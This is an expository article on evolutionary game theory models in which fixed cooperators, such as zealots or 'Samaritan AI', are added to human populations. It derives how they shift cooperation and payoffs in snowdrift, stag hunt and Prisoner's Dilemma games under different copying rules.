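# Machines That Always Cooperate and the Defectors They Subsidize

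## The games, the population model and three ways to measure cooperation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members copy those who do well. A fixed cooperator is an agent that cooperates in every encounter and never changes its strategy, such as a machine that helps everyone it meets, including people who never help back. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) added such machines, which they call Samaritan AI, to a model population of humans and worked out whether the humans became more or less cooperative.

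Suppose that a person who receives help gains 3 and the helper loses 1. A person who helps others gains 3 from meeting the machine and loses 1 by helping it, for a net gain of 2. A person who never helps keeps all 3. The machine therefore subsidizes people who never help, but it also sets an example of cooperation that people may copy. Whether people end up more cooperative depends on the game they play and on how closely they follow payoffs when they copy. It also depends, more than it should, on what the modeller counts as cooperation.

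### The four games

Each game has two players, who each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get R each (the reward) and two defectors get P each (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game it is. Each row below lists the entries of one payoff matrix, which are the payoffs to the player making the move.

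| Game | Order | Cooperate against a cooperator (R) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Defect against a defector (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | T > R > P > S | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

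In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Yet two players who both defect score only 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

The donation game is the special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting then saves c against any partner, whereas in the table's Prisoner's Dilemma it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Many papers use a donation game and call it a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) lists a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5,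 which is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Clearing the road is worth 1.5 to each of them and takes 1 unit of labour, which they split if both shovel. If both shovel, each gets 1. If only one shovels, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither shovels, both get 0. So each driver does best by shovelling only when the other doesn't. According to EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, the general condition is that cooperators also get some benefit from their own cooperation.

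In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who hunts it alone catches nothing. Each hunter's best move is to do whatever the other does. The ordering in the table allows T to equal P, for example when a hare is worth the same whether or not the other hunter went for the stag.

### The population and the rule for copying

Most of these models begin with a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Each strategy's average payoff then depends only on x, the share of cooperators. In the table's snowdrift game, a cooperator averages 0.5 + 0.5x and a defector averages 1.5x. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.5, and cooperators earn more below that point while defectors earn more above it. If people follow payoffs closely, the population therefore settles at one half. The table's stag hunt also balances at one half, but that balance is a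 tipping point, with cooperation spreading to everyone above it and dying out below it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn more at every value of x.

The population consists of adaptive players and programmed agents. Adaptive players usually stand for humans and may switch strategy by imitating others. Programmed agents follow a preset rule, such as always cooperating, always defecting, or cooperating only with partners who meet some condition. An agent that always cooperates is called a zealot or committed cooperator, among other names, and it benefits everyone it plays with, including defectors. Cardillo and Masuda contrast their zealots with the "cooperation facilitators" of an earlier model by Mauro Mobilia, which raised the payoffs of cooperators and gave defectors nothing.

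Copying usually follows the Fermi rule. Take a snowdrift population in which 40% cooperate. Cooperators average 0.7 and defectors 0.6, so the payoff gap (the average payoff of an adaptive cooperator minus that of an adaptive defector) is 0.1. One update step begins with a random draw of two players, a learner and a role model. If both already play the same strategy, nothing changes. If they differ, the learner takes over the role model's strategy with probability

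1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the learner's, and β is the selection strength.

Suppose a defector is the learner, a cooperator is the role model, and the payoff difference is +0.1. With β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the learner switches with probability 0.5. The probability rises to 0.525 with β = 1, 0.73 with β = 10, and above 0.9999 with β = 100. If the cooperator were the learner and the defector the role model, the probabilities for the same four values of β would be 0.5, 0.475, 0.27 and almost 0. People therefore often copy someone who earns less when β is low, but almost never when β is high, even if the difference is small. A fixed cooperator never switches, though it can still be a role model for others.

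The main alternative is the Moran process, in which a randomly chosen adaptive player copies the strategy of a "parent" drawn from the whole population with probability proportional to fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, so every player is equally likely to be the parent when w = 0, and the probability is proportional to payoff when w = 1.

Values of β and w do not translate directly into one another, and even two values of β may not be comparable, so "weak selection" can mean different things in different papers. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) gives an example for w. With w = 0.1, a temptation of 2 and a lowest payoff of 0, the fittest possible player is only 11/9 times as likely to become a parent as the least fit. The effect of β depends on the size of the payoffs. Cardillo and Masuda average a player's payoff over all opponents in the well-mixed case but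 add it up over neighbours in their main network simulations. With six neighbours on average, selection at β = 10 is roughly six times as strong in those simulations.

### Cooperation among people, cooperation overall, and total payoff

Papers on this subject report at least three different quantities, often under the same name, "cooperation", or as if they rose and fell together. Cooperation among adaptive players is the share of humans who cooperate. Cooperation in the whole population is the share of humans and machines that cooperate. Total payoff is the sum of what everyone earns.

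These measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 people play the snowdrift game in the table under very strong selection. They settle at 50 cooperators, and everyone's average payoff is 0.75. If machines that always cooperate replace 20 of the people, the population again settles at 50 cooperators, because cooperating and defecting still have equal payoffs only when half of all players cooperate. But 20 of those cooperators are machines, so only 30 of the 80 people cooperate.

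| Fixed cooperators among 100 players | Cooperation among adaptive players | Cooperation in the whole population | Total payoff | Average payoff of an adaptive player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (50 of 100) | 50% | 75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 37.5% (30 of 80) | 50% | 75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0% (0 of 40) | 60% | 84 | 0.90 |

With 20 machines, cooperation among people has fallen by a quarter while overall cooperation and total payoff have not moved. The usual name for this fall is crowding out: the machines already supply the cooperation, so people supply less. With 60 machines no human cooperates any longer, and yet the population as a whole is more cooperative and richer than it was at the start. (The figures ignore the small correction for the fact that nobody plays against themselves.)

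*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reaches the same result in general form. As long as the fixed cooperators make up less than the equilibrium share, the rational agents reduce their own cooperation by an equal amount, and overall cooperation does not change. Once the fixed cooperators exceed that share, only they cooperate.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Cardillo and Masuda count cooperation only among adaptive players, and they conclude that more zealots mean less cooperation in the snowdrift game under strong selection. With the payoffs in the table and β taken to its limit, their equations give a cooperating share of (1 − f)/2 among adaptive players, where f is the number of zealots per adaptive player and is at most 1. If zealots are counted too, the share is one half at every such f, so adding zealots within this range lowers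 cooperation among adaptive players but not in the population as a whole.

Which of the three measures is right depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the road cleared should look at the whole population, while someone who fears that people will lose the habit of helping should look at the adaptive players. *The art of compensation* (2022), a study of mixed teams of adaptive players and artificial agents, separates the two because it treats the capacity to cooperate as a human skill that dependence on machines might wear down. Its published version reports how often teams avert a shared loss and, separately, how much the adaptive individuals cooperate.

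Total payoff rises with whole-population cooperation in the donation game, where each cooperator adds b − c on average, but not in every game. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.9, R = 1, S = 0.9 and P = 0, the average payoff peaks at about 1.09 when 78% of the population cooperates and falls to 1 when everyone does. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) measures outcomes by total payoff and gives conditions under which altruists lower it. However, its altruists choose whichever move raises total payoff, so the result does not apply directly to agents that always cooperate.

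Another question is whether to include the machines' payoffs in the sum. In the last row of the table, the people average 0.90 and the machines 0.80. A machine has no use for its payoff, but whoever runs it bears its costs.

### Adding machines and replacing people

Some models add programmed agents to a population of fixed size, and others turn existing players into programmed agents. Masuda adds them: his adaptive players have a total density of 1, and y is the density of zealots on top. Booker and colleagues, in their well-mixed model, likewise take N humans plus M machines, but they report the machines' share of everyone, M/(N + M). Call that share α. The conversion is

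α = y / (1 + y) and y = α / (1 − α).

Adding 25 machines to 100 people gives y = 0.25 and α = 0.2. Replacing 20 of 100 people with machines gives the same mixture, which has the same effect in a large well-mixed population, so 37.5% of the people cooperate in the snowdrift example either way.

The two conventions are easy to confuse because a paper can use the same symbol for both. Cardillo and Masuda replace players with zealots in their simulations but add zealots to the population in their infinite-population equations. A zealot fraction of 0.4 therefore means 40% of all players in the simulations but 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, in the equations. Booker and colleagues add machines in the well-mixed case. In their network simulations, they convert randomly chosen members of the population into machines, and each machine has the same neighbours as the person it replaced.

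Adding machines also inflates the total payoff, because there are more players. With 25 machines added to the snowdrift population of 100, the total rises from 75 to 93.75, though each player's average payoff stays at 0.75. Comparisons across population sizes should use the average payoff per player.

### From zealots to hybrid populations

The idea of zealots came from models of opinion. In the voter model, each person adopts the opinion of someone else picked at random, and a zealot is a voter who never changes opinion. Cardillo and Masuda report that a vanishingly small fraction of zealots can shift the outcome in the voter model, whereas models in which people follow a local majority need a sizeable fraction. When β = 0, the Fermi rule amounts to the same random copying as in the voter model, so results from opinion models reappear in games when selection is weak.

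Pacheco and Santos (2011) described a similar figure in evolutionary games, the "pathological altruist", in their book chapter *The messianic effect of pathological altruism*. A year later, Masuda took zealots directly from the opinion models and pointed out that the opinions in those models are equally strong, while in a social dilemma defection has a higher payoff than cooperation. Researchers have since studied zealots in larger groups. In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that in stag hunts with many players, a minority of zealots helps cooperation get started but lowers the level at which it settles.

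Other models treat the fixed agent as a machine among humans. In 2022, *The art of compensation* put artificial agents whose fixed behaviour was not always cooperative into teams with adaptive players. The Samaritan AI that Booker and colleagues studied in 2023 is mathematically almost identical to Masuda's zealot. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend such hard-coded agents as a source of intuition but concede that they are far simpler than current autonomous systems. They add that the models usually treat artificial agents as independent of one another, though real ones may belong to the same company and act together.

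## What a fixed cooperator does to the payoffs of cooperators and defectors

Fixed cooperators influence adaptive players in two ways. They change how much cooperators and defectors earn (the payoff effect), and they give players more cooperators to imitate (the copying effect). Defectors earn more by exploiting the machines, but cooperators also earn more when they meet one, so the payoff effect favors imitating whichever gains more. This can be calculated from the game's four payoffs alone.

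### Deriving the payoff gap

Take a large well-mixed population in which fixed cooperators make up a share α of everyone, and in which a share x of the adaptive players cooperate. A player's next partner is a machine with probability α and an adaptive player with probability 1 − α. The partner therefore cooperates with probability

q = α + (1 − α)x

and defects with probability 1 − q = (1 − α)(1 − x). An adaptive cooperator earns R from a cooperating partner and S from a defecting one, for an average of qR + (1 − q)S. A defector averages qT + (1 − q)P. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the payoff gap:

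(R − T)[(1 − α)x + α] + (S − P)(1 − α)(1 − x).

Booker and colleagues use this expression for their Samaritan AI. To find the effect of more machines, hold x fixed and differentiate with respect to α. The result is

(1 − x)(R + P − T − S).

Since 1 − x is never negative, the sign depends on the second bracket, which is negative when T − R is larger than P − S. A player gains T − R by defecting against a cooperator and P − S by defecting against a defector. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, call the first motive greed and the second fear.

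The rule holds because a larger share of machines replaces some meetings with defectors with meetings with cooperators. Defecting yields P − S more than cooperating against a defector, and T − R more against a cooperator. If T − R is larger than P − S, adding machines therefore makes defecting more attractive relative to cooperating. The rule includes the factor 1 − x because when every adaptive player already cooperates, there are no meetings with defectors for machines to replace.

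### Applying the test to each game

The table below compares the payoff gap without machines to the gap when machines make up 25% of the population. In both cases, 20% of adaptive players cooperate, so adding the machines raises the chance of meeting a cooperator from 0.2 to 0.4.

| Game | T − R | P − S | Gap without machines | Gap with 25% machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.20 | −1.40 |
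| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.42 | −0.34 |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Snowdrift game, T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5, P = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt, R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0, S = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

In the donation game, cooperators and defectors both receive b from every machine they meet. The defector's average payoff in the example doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, and the cooperator's rises from −0.4 to 0.2. Each has gained 0.6, so the gap stays at −c. The machines do subsidize defectors here, but they pay cooperators exactly the same subsidy. Under the Fermi rule only the difference between payoffs counts, so the subsidy by itself gives nobody a new reason to switch. (Under the Moran process an equal gain for both even shrinks the defectors' relative advantage.)

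Finite populations need a small correction because nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. Under the finite-population payoffs that Booker and colleagues give, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is −c − b/(N + M − 1) in a donation game with N people and M machines. With b = 3, c = 1 and 100 people, adding 50 machines changes this gap only from −1.030 to −1.020. Nearly all of the increase in cooperation that Booker and colleagues find with Samaritan AI in the donation game must therefore come from copying.

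In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, fixed cooperators can widen or narrow the defectors' advantage. Masuda sets R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1, so defecting gains nothing against another defector. The whole advantage comes from exploiting cooperators, and fixed cooperators widen it by adding more players to exploit. In the game in the second row of the table, they narrow the advantage, because defecting there mainly protects against exploitation, and that protection is less valuable among machines that never exploit anyone. Defectors still earn more than cooperators in both games, whatever the number of machines.

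In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the definition of the game alone determines which way machines move the gap. In every snowdrift game T is larger than R and S is larger than P, so T − R is positive, P − S is negative, and machines always move the gap against cooperation. In every stag hunt both signs are reversed, so machines always move the gap towards cooperation.

### Crowding out in the snowdrift game

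The example of the two drivers in the snow shows why the effect is negative. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* uses b for the value of getting home and c for the labour of clearing the road. A driver whose partner shovels saves c/2 by staying in the car, while one whose partner won't shovel gains b − c by doing all the work. A selfish driver therefore has a reason to shovel only when the partner won't, and a machine that always shovels makes that situation rarer.

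With the payoffs from the table (b = 1.5 and c = 1), 100 people on their own settle at 50 cooperators and an average of 0.75, as before. If 50 machines join them, 100 of the 150 players cooperate before anyone changes strategy, so a cooperator averages 0.83 and a defector averages 1.00. Both gain, but defectors gain more, so cooperators begin to copy them. Each switch lowers the share of cooperators and narrows the difference in payoffs. When only 25 people still cooperate, half of the 150 players are cooperators and everyone averages 0.75 again, so the machines raise people's payoffs only during the adjustment.

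For any number of machines, let z be the number of fixed cooperators per adaptive player. The payoff gap in this game is 0.5 − q, with q = (x + z)/(1 + z), and setting it to zero brings back the earlier formula for the cooperating share of adaptive players:

x = (1 − z)/2.

The machines crowd out human cooperation, which falls to a quarter at z = 0.5 and to zero at z = 1, while cooperation in the whole population stays at one half.

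Guo and colleagues derive a more general version with replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. Their human players copy only other humans, so the copying effect is absent and the results show the payoff effect alone. Let x̂ be the share of people who cooperate when there are no machines, and let φ be the probability that a machine cooperates in any given encounter. The new balance point is

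x = x̂ + z(x̂ − φ),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A machine that always cooperates has φ = 1, and each one added per person lowers the cooperating share by 1 − x̂. A machine that cooperates with probability x̂ has no effect on the balance point. It behaves like the average person who was already there.

The less labour cooperation takes, the more machines are needed to eliminate human cooperation. Human cooperation reaches zero at z = (S − P)/(T − R) machines per person, or 2(b − c)/c in the drivers' terms. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, z is 1. If c falls to 0.5, z rises to 4, because 80% of people shovel before any machines are added and each machine displaces only a fifth of a human cooperator.

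The formula also implies that machines that always defect increase human cooperation in the snowdrift game, a result Guo and colleagues emphasize. With T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, about 71% of people cooperate on their own. Adding 40 machines that always defect to every 100 people makes all 100 people cooperate. Whether this is an improvement depends heavily on the measure. Human cooperation rises, but the 100 cooperators are still about 71% of the 140 players, so the average human payoff stays at 0.86.

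Crowding out also appears in a game with a threshold. In *The art of compensation*, groups of six need at least three contributors, and if they fall short, everyone risks losing what they have left. Adaptive players again copy only one another. When the risk is high and the artificial agents usually contribute, the adaptive players contribute far less than in groups without agents. At high risk, they can cut back so much that some mixed groups with cooperative agents reach the threshold less often than groups of only adaptive players. This is worse than the snowdrift result, where overall cooperation stays constant.

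### Simulations in which players can copy the machines

Cardillo and Masuda tested the snowdrift game in a setting that includes both effects. They simulated a well-mixed population of 10,000 agents under the Fermi rule with β = 10 and the snowdrift payoffs used above. They raised the share of zealots from zero to one half and averaged 50 runs at each step. They describe the zealots as having "little effect" on the level of cooperation in this game, but cooperation among adaptive players fell as the share of zealots rose. They attribute this to defectors exploiting the zealots.

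The decline is smaller than (1 − z)/2 implies because players sometimes copy a zealot even when defecting pays slightly more. In Cardillo and Masuda's equations for an infinite population, gains and losses of cooperators balance when

x = (x + z) × exp(β × payoff gap).

The right side contains x + z because a defector can copy either an adaptive cooperator or a zealot. If β is very large, the two sides match only when the payoff gap is almost zero, which brings back the equal-payoff result. Solving the equation with the snowdrift payoffs gives the following shares.

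| Fixed cooperators per adaptive player (z) | Equal payoffs, (1 − z)/2 | β = 100 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 30% |

At β = 100, crowding out is nearly complete. At β = 10, it is partial, and cooperation in the whole population rises from 50% to about 65% when there is one machine per person. The machines can therefore reduce human cooperation while increasing total cooperation, even in the game where the payoff effect is most clearly harmful. Masuda used the same four payoffs with the Moran process and found that well over half of the adaptive players themselves cooperated across a wide range of conditions, particularly under weak selection.

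The stag hunt responded much more sharply in the same simulations. Almost none of the adaptive players cooperated when there were few zealots, and all of them did once zealots made up about 15% of the population. The payoff effect explains part of this. With the stag hunt payoffs in the table, the balance point is again (1 − z)/2, as in the snowdrift game, but here it is a tipping point. Machines that lower it from 50% to 25% therefore make cooperation easier to establish, whereas the same drop in the snowdrift game means that fewer adaptive players cooperate.

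Lowering the tipping point helps a population that starts with no human cooperators only if there are enough machines to bring it down to zero. At β = 100, Cardillo and Masuda's equations show no sudden switch for the numbers of zealots they examined, and the outcome still depends on where the population starts. At β = 10, the state with little cooperation disappears at about 0.4 zealots per adaptive player, or 29% of the total population. The simulations switched earlier, at 15%, possibly because each simulated agent played only about ten games per round, which made its payoff a noisy estimate of the average used in the equations. Because the two results differ, the threshold's exact value is less certain than its existence.

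Cardillo and Masuda also varied T and S widely, in populations of 1,000. Zealots had a small, gradual effect in all of the snowdrift games and a sudden effect in all of the stag hunts, while results were mixed in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. This agrees with the sign test, which gives a single result for snowdrift games and a single result for stag hunts, but not for Prisoner's Dilemmas, although copying also contributed to the simulated outcomes.

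### Vaccination

Cardillo and Masuda suggest vaccination as a real case of crowding out. People who get vaccinated no matter what are the fixed cooperators. They lower the risk of infection for everyone else, including the defectors who skip the vaccine, and that gives others less reason to get vaccinated. Cardillo and Masuda propose this as an extension of their snowdrift result but do not model it.

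Reviews of models that do include committed vaccinators report the opposite outcome. According to *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), committed vaccinators increase uptake because their neighbours imitate them and clusters of vaccinated people form around them. *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (2019) likewise describes them as role models who extend coverage. The incentive that Cardillo and Masuda describe still exists, since a person surrounded by vaccinated neighbours has a lower risk of infection, but imitation outweighed it in the models under review. Vaccination therefore clearly illustrates the payoff effect but is poor evidence that crowding out prevails in practice.

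### Is there any cooperation to undermine?

One objection is that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed cooperators cannot destroy cooperation that would disappear anyway. If players can only always cooperate or always defect, defectors earn more at every level of cooperation, and a well-mixed population without machines ends up with almost no cooperators. Fixed cooperators can still raise defectors' payoffs and, in some versions of the game, widen the payoff gap.

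The objection is correct about the long-run outcome. Guo and colleagues prove that when humans copy only other humans, the Prisoner's Dilemma ends in full defection, however many machines there are and however likely they are to cooperate. The machines change only how quickly the population gets there. If players can also copy the machines, human cooperation ends up slightly above zero. With Cardillo and Masuda's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (a donation game with a constant gap of −0.5), β = 10 and one zealot per adaptive player, their equation gives a cooperating share of about 0.7%.

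Under this objection, the subsidy still exists but does not lower cooperation in this particular setting. The objection does not apply to the snowdrift game, where half of the people in the example cooperate before any machine is added. It also does not apply to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which something else sustains cooperation, such as players who meet repeatedly and stop helping those who don't help back. Defectors in such a population lose help, and a machine that keeps helping them reduces that loss. A model with only two unconditional strategies leaves out players who stop helping defectors, so it cannot show this kind of harm.

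## How being copied can offset being exploited

A fixed cooperator can raise cooperation even where defecting always earns more, because people who imitate others sometimes copy someone who earns less. Suppose 50 cooperators and 50 defectors play a donation game in which the selection strength β times the cost c equals 0.1. Under the Fermi rule, a defector who compares herself with a cooperator switches with probability 0.475, and a cooperator who compares himself with a defector switches with probability 0.525. Both comparisons are equally frequent, so defection slowly spreads.

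Adding 10 machines that always cooperate creates 50 × 60 = 3,000 ways to pair a defecting learner with a cooperating role model. Of these comparisons, 475 in 1,000 end in a switch, giving 1,425 switches to cooperation. There are still 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a cooperating learner with a defecting role model, and these produce about 1,312 switches to defection. Cooperation now gains ground, although defectors still earn more than cooperators. The machines tip the balance because people can copy them but they never copy anyone. With βc = 1, the same calculation gives 807 switches to cooperation and 1,828 to defection, so defection wins easily.

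### Masuda's condition for full cooperation

Masuda built his 2012 model around this asymmetry. He started from evidence that cooperation can spread through a social network by contagion, and that people who have received help often help someone else. Theories of payoff-maximizing players do not explain this on their own. If behaviour spreads this way, people must be paying only limited attention to payoffs when they copy. He gives military service, team sports and perhaps charity campaigns as examples of settings where some people cooperate unconditionally.

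His main game has R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1, and players copy by the Moran process with selection strength w. For every adaptive player there are y fixed cooperators (the quantity written z in the previous section). All adaptive players end up cooperating if

T ≤ 1 + y/w.

The condition comes from comparing how likely the last defector is to vanish with how likely it is to multiply. Suppose one of n adaptive players is a defector. Each cooperator earns 1 and has fitness 1, while the defector earns T and has fitness 1 + w(T − 1). In one update, the defector is the learner with probability 1/n, in which case it almost certainly copies a cooperator. Much more often the learner is a cooperator, who copies the defector with a probability of about (1 + w(T − 1)) / (n(1 + y)), because the pool of possible parents contains n(1 + y) players. The defector is therefore more likely to vanish than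 to multiply when 1 + y is larger than 1 + w(T − 1), which rearranges to Masuda's condition. The machines have to enlarge the pool of cooperating role models by at least as much as exploitation raises the defector's fitness.

With 5 machines per 100 people, y = 0.05. If w = 0.1, everyone cooperates as long as T is at most 1.5, so a defector among cooperators can earn 50% more than they do and still die out. If w = 1, the limit falls to 1.05. Beyond the limit, some people still cooperate, and Masuda's formula for the equilibrium gives these shares of adaptive players:

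| Temptation T | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 55% | 3% |

Without machines, every entry would be zero. In this particular Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed cooperators also widen the defectors' payoff advantage, which works against the copying effect. At w = 0.1, the copying effect easily outweighs this.

Masuda also tried less reliable zealots, which cooperate automatically with probability p when it is their turn to update and otherwise copy like anyone else. At w = 0.1, nearly everyone cooperated unless both p and the number of zealots were small. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 made little difference, but the number of zealots mattered a great deal. The starting level of cooperation did not affect the outcome, so a population in which everyone except a few zealots began as a defector could still become cooperative.

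### The threshold under the Fermi rule

In the donation game the payoff gap is −c whatever the machines do, which makes the copying effect easy to isolate. The balance equation from the previous section becomes

x = (x + y) × exp(−βc),

and solving it for x gives

x = y / (exp(βc) − 1).

Everyone cooperates once the right side reaches 1, at y = exp(βc) − 1. As a share of the whole population, α = y/(1 + y), the threshold is

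α = 1 − exp(−βc).

The benefit b does not appear, since cooperators and defectors receive it equally.

| βc | Machines per person for full cooperation | Machines as a share of everyone | Cooperation among people at y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 6% |
| 5 | 147 | 0.993 | 0.07% |

The last-defector argument also works for the Fermi rule in Masuda's game, but it gives a different threshold. Under the Moran process, y must be at least w(T − 1), and under the Fermi rule it must be at least exp(β(T − 1)) − 1. These thresholds are almost the same when selection is weak. But w cannot exceed 1, so with T = 1.5 the Moran threshold is never more than one machine for every two people, while the Fermi threshold grows exponentially with β. Masuda checked his results against the Fermi rule and found them qualitatively unchanged, but he used β = 0.5, at which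 0.28 machines per person are enough for T = 1.5. At β = 10, the setting of the later simulations by Cardillo and Masuda, the threshold is 147 machines per person.

Booker and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind in their 2023 preprint, but their simplified version contains an error. Their general formula allows different selection strengths for copying people and copying machines. If both equal β, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−βc) in the donation game, but the preprint gives an expression equal to 1/(1 + exp(βc)), which is 0.475 at βc = 0.1 and 0.27 at βc = 1. That expression implies that stronger selection makes full cooperation easier to reach, which contradicts their finding that Samaritan machines work best when selection is weak. The general formula is correct, and in the donation game it gives the exact value of a threshold whose existence they inferred only from numerical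 simulations.

*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the preprint, keeps the finding about weak selection. It adds that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation is higher if they ignore the machines' payoffs. People who compare payoffs closely see that a machine earns less than a defector and don't copy it, so machines have more influence when people ignore what they earn. Under the preprint's general formula, if people copy a machine with probability one half whatever it earns, but still follow payoffs when they copy each other, the machine share needed for full cooperation falls from 0.63 to 0.48 at βc = 1. Under very strong selection, it falls from nearly 1 to two thirds.

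### Why two papers disagree about the snowdrift game

Masuda (2012) and Cardillo and Masuda (2020) used the same snowdrift payoffs, T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0. Fixed cooperators raise cooperation among adaptive players above one half in the 2012 paper, but lower it in the main simulations of the 2020 paper. Both results are correct. They differ because the papers use different copying rules and very different strengths of selection, though both call it "strong selection".

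In the Moran process, the number of new cooperators equals the number of new defectors when

(x + y) × fitness of a cooperator = x × fitness of a defector.

At w = 1 fitness is simply the payoff. With q = (x + y)/(1 + y) as the chance of meeting a cooperator, a cooperator earns 0.5 + 0.5q and a defector earns 1.5q. Substituting these and dividing by q leaves

x = 0.5 + y,

so 10 machines per 100 people raise human cooperation from 50% to 60%. At that point a cooperator earns 0.82 and a defector 0.95, which is 17% more. The population stays there because it also contains 17% more cooperating role models (0.7 per person, counting machines) than adaptive cooperators who could defect (0.6 per person).

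Under the Fermi rule, the balance is

x = (x + y) × exp(β(0.5 − q)).

With y = 0.1, this gives x = 0.62 at β = 1 and x = 0.47 at β = 10.

| Copying rule, with 10 machines per 100 people | Cooperation among adaptive players |
|---|---|
| Moran process, w = 0.1 | 100% |
| Moran process, w = 1 | 60% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 62% |
| Fermi rule, β = 4 | 50% |
| Fermi rule, β = 10 | 47% |
| Fermi rule, very large β | 45% |

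Without machines, every row would read 50%. The switch from a rise to a fall comes at β = 4, and a short calculation shows why. Start at one half and add a small number y of machines per person. The stock of cooperating role models grows from 0.5 to 0.5 + y, a proportional increase of 2y. The machines also lower the payoff gap by about y/2, which reduces the odds of copying a cooperator by a proportion of βy/2. The two changes cancel when 2y = βy/2. For snowdrift games in general, the same reasoning puts the crossover at

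β = 1/(T − R) + 1/(S − P).

Below this value, the first few machines make people more cooperative, and above it they crowd people out.

The Moran process never reaches a β that high with these payoffs. It responds to payoffs relative to their average, which is 0.75 at the starting point, so its maximum, w = 1, is equivalent to a β of 1/0.75, or about 1.3. The same is true in any snowdrift game with P = 0, because the balance at w = 1 is x = (S + yR)/(T − R + S), which rises with every machine added until everyone cooperates. A researcher who used only the Moran process would conclude that machines never crowd out cooperation in such games, while one who simulated the Fermi rule only at β = 10 would conclude that they always do.

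Cardillo and Masuda note the reversal in their own equations, which show human cooperation rising with the number of zealots at β = 1. Their appendix also covers replicator dynamics, the large-population version of the Moran process, and the equation for w = 1 has the same solution, 0.5 + y. They report that under this rule about 0.3 zealots per adaptive player bring full cooperation in the snowdrift game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. The disagreement between the two papers therefore also exists within the 2020 paper.

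When a population includes fixed agents, the strength of selection can also change which strategy is more common. According to *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, this does not happen in an ordinary game with two players and two strategies, for any imitation process. But in the snowdrift game with 10 machines per 100 people, most people cooperate at a selection strength of β = 1 and most defect at β = 10. Weak-selection results, which are often the only ones researchers can derive on paper, therefore need a separate check when some agents never change.

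### If people do not copy the machines

All of these gains depend on the assumption that a person treats a machine as a possible role model. Without it, the machines still change what people earn, but cooperators and defectors can only recruit from each other. Cooperation among people then changes at a rate proportional to

x(1 − x) × tanh(β × payoff gap / 2).

Because tanh has the same sign as its argument, cooperation rises when the gap is positive and falls when it is negative, for every β above zero. The results Guo and colleagues found with replicator dynamics therefore also hold under the Fermi rule. The donation game returns to defection, and the snowdrift game settles at x = (1 − y)/2, with complete crowding out even under very weak selection. The Moran process gives the same two results, so the rules no longer conflict once the copying effect is gone.

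Selection strength still determines how long the decline takes. In the donation game, it is about nine times slower at βc = 0.1 than at βc = 1. In a short experiment or simulation under weak selection, a slow decline could easily look like stable cooperation.

People may copy machines less readily than they copy each other. If they choose a machine as a role model only a tenth as often as they choose a given person, the crossover in the snowdrift game drops from β = 4 to β = 0.4. At β = 1 and y = 0.1, human cooperation is then about 47%, compared with 62% under full copying and 45% under none. The machines now slightly reduce cooperation. This seriously weakens the case for applying the optimistic results to AI, because the models assume that people copy machines as readily as they copy each other, and the outcome is very sensitive to that assumption.

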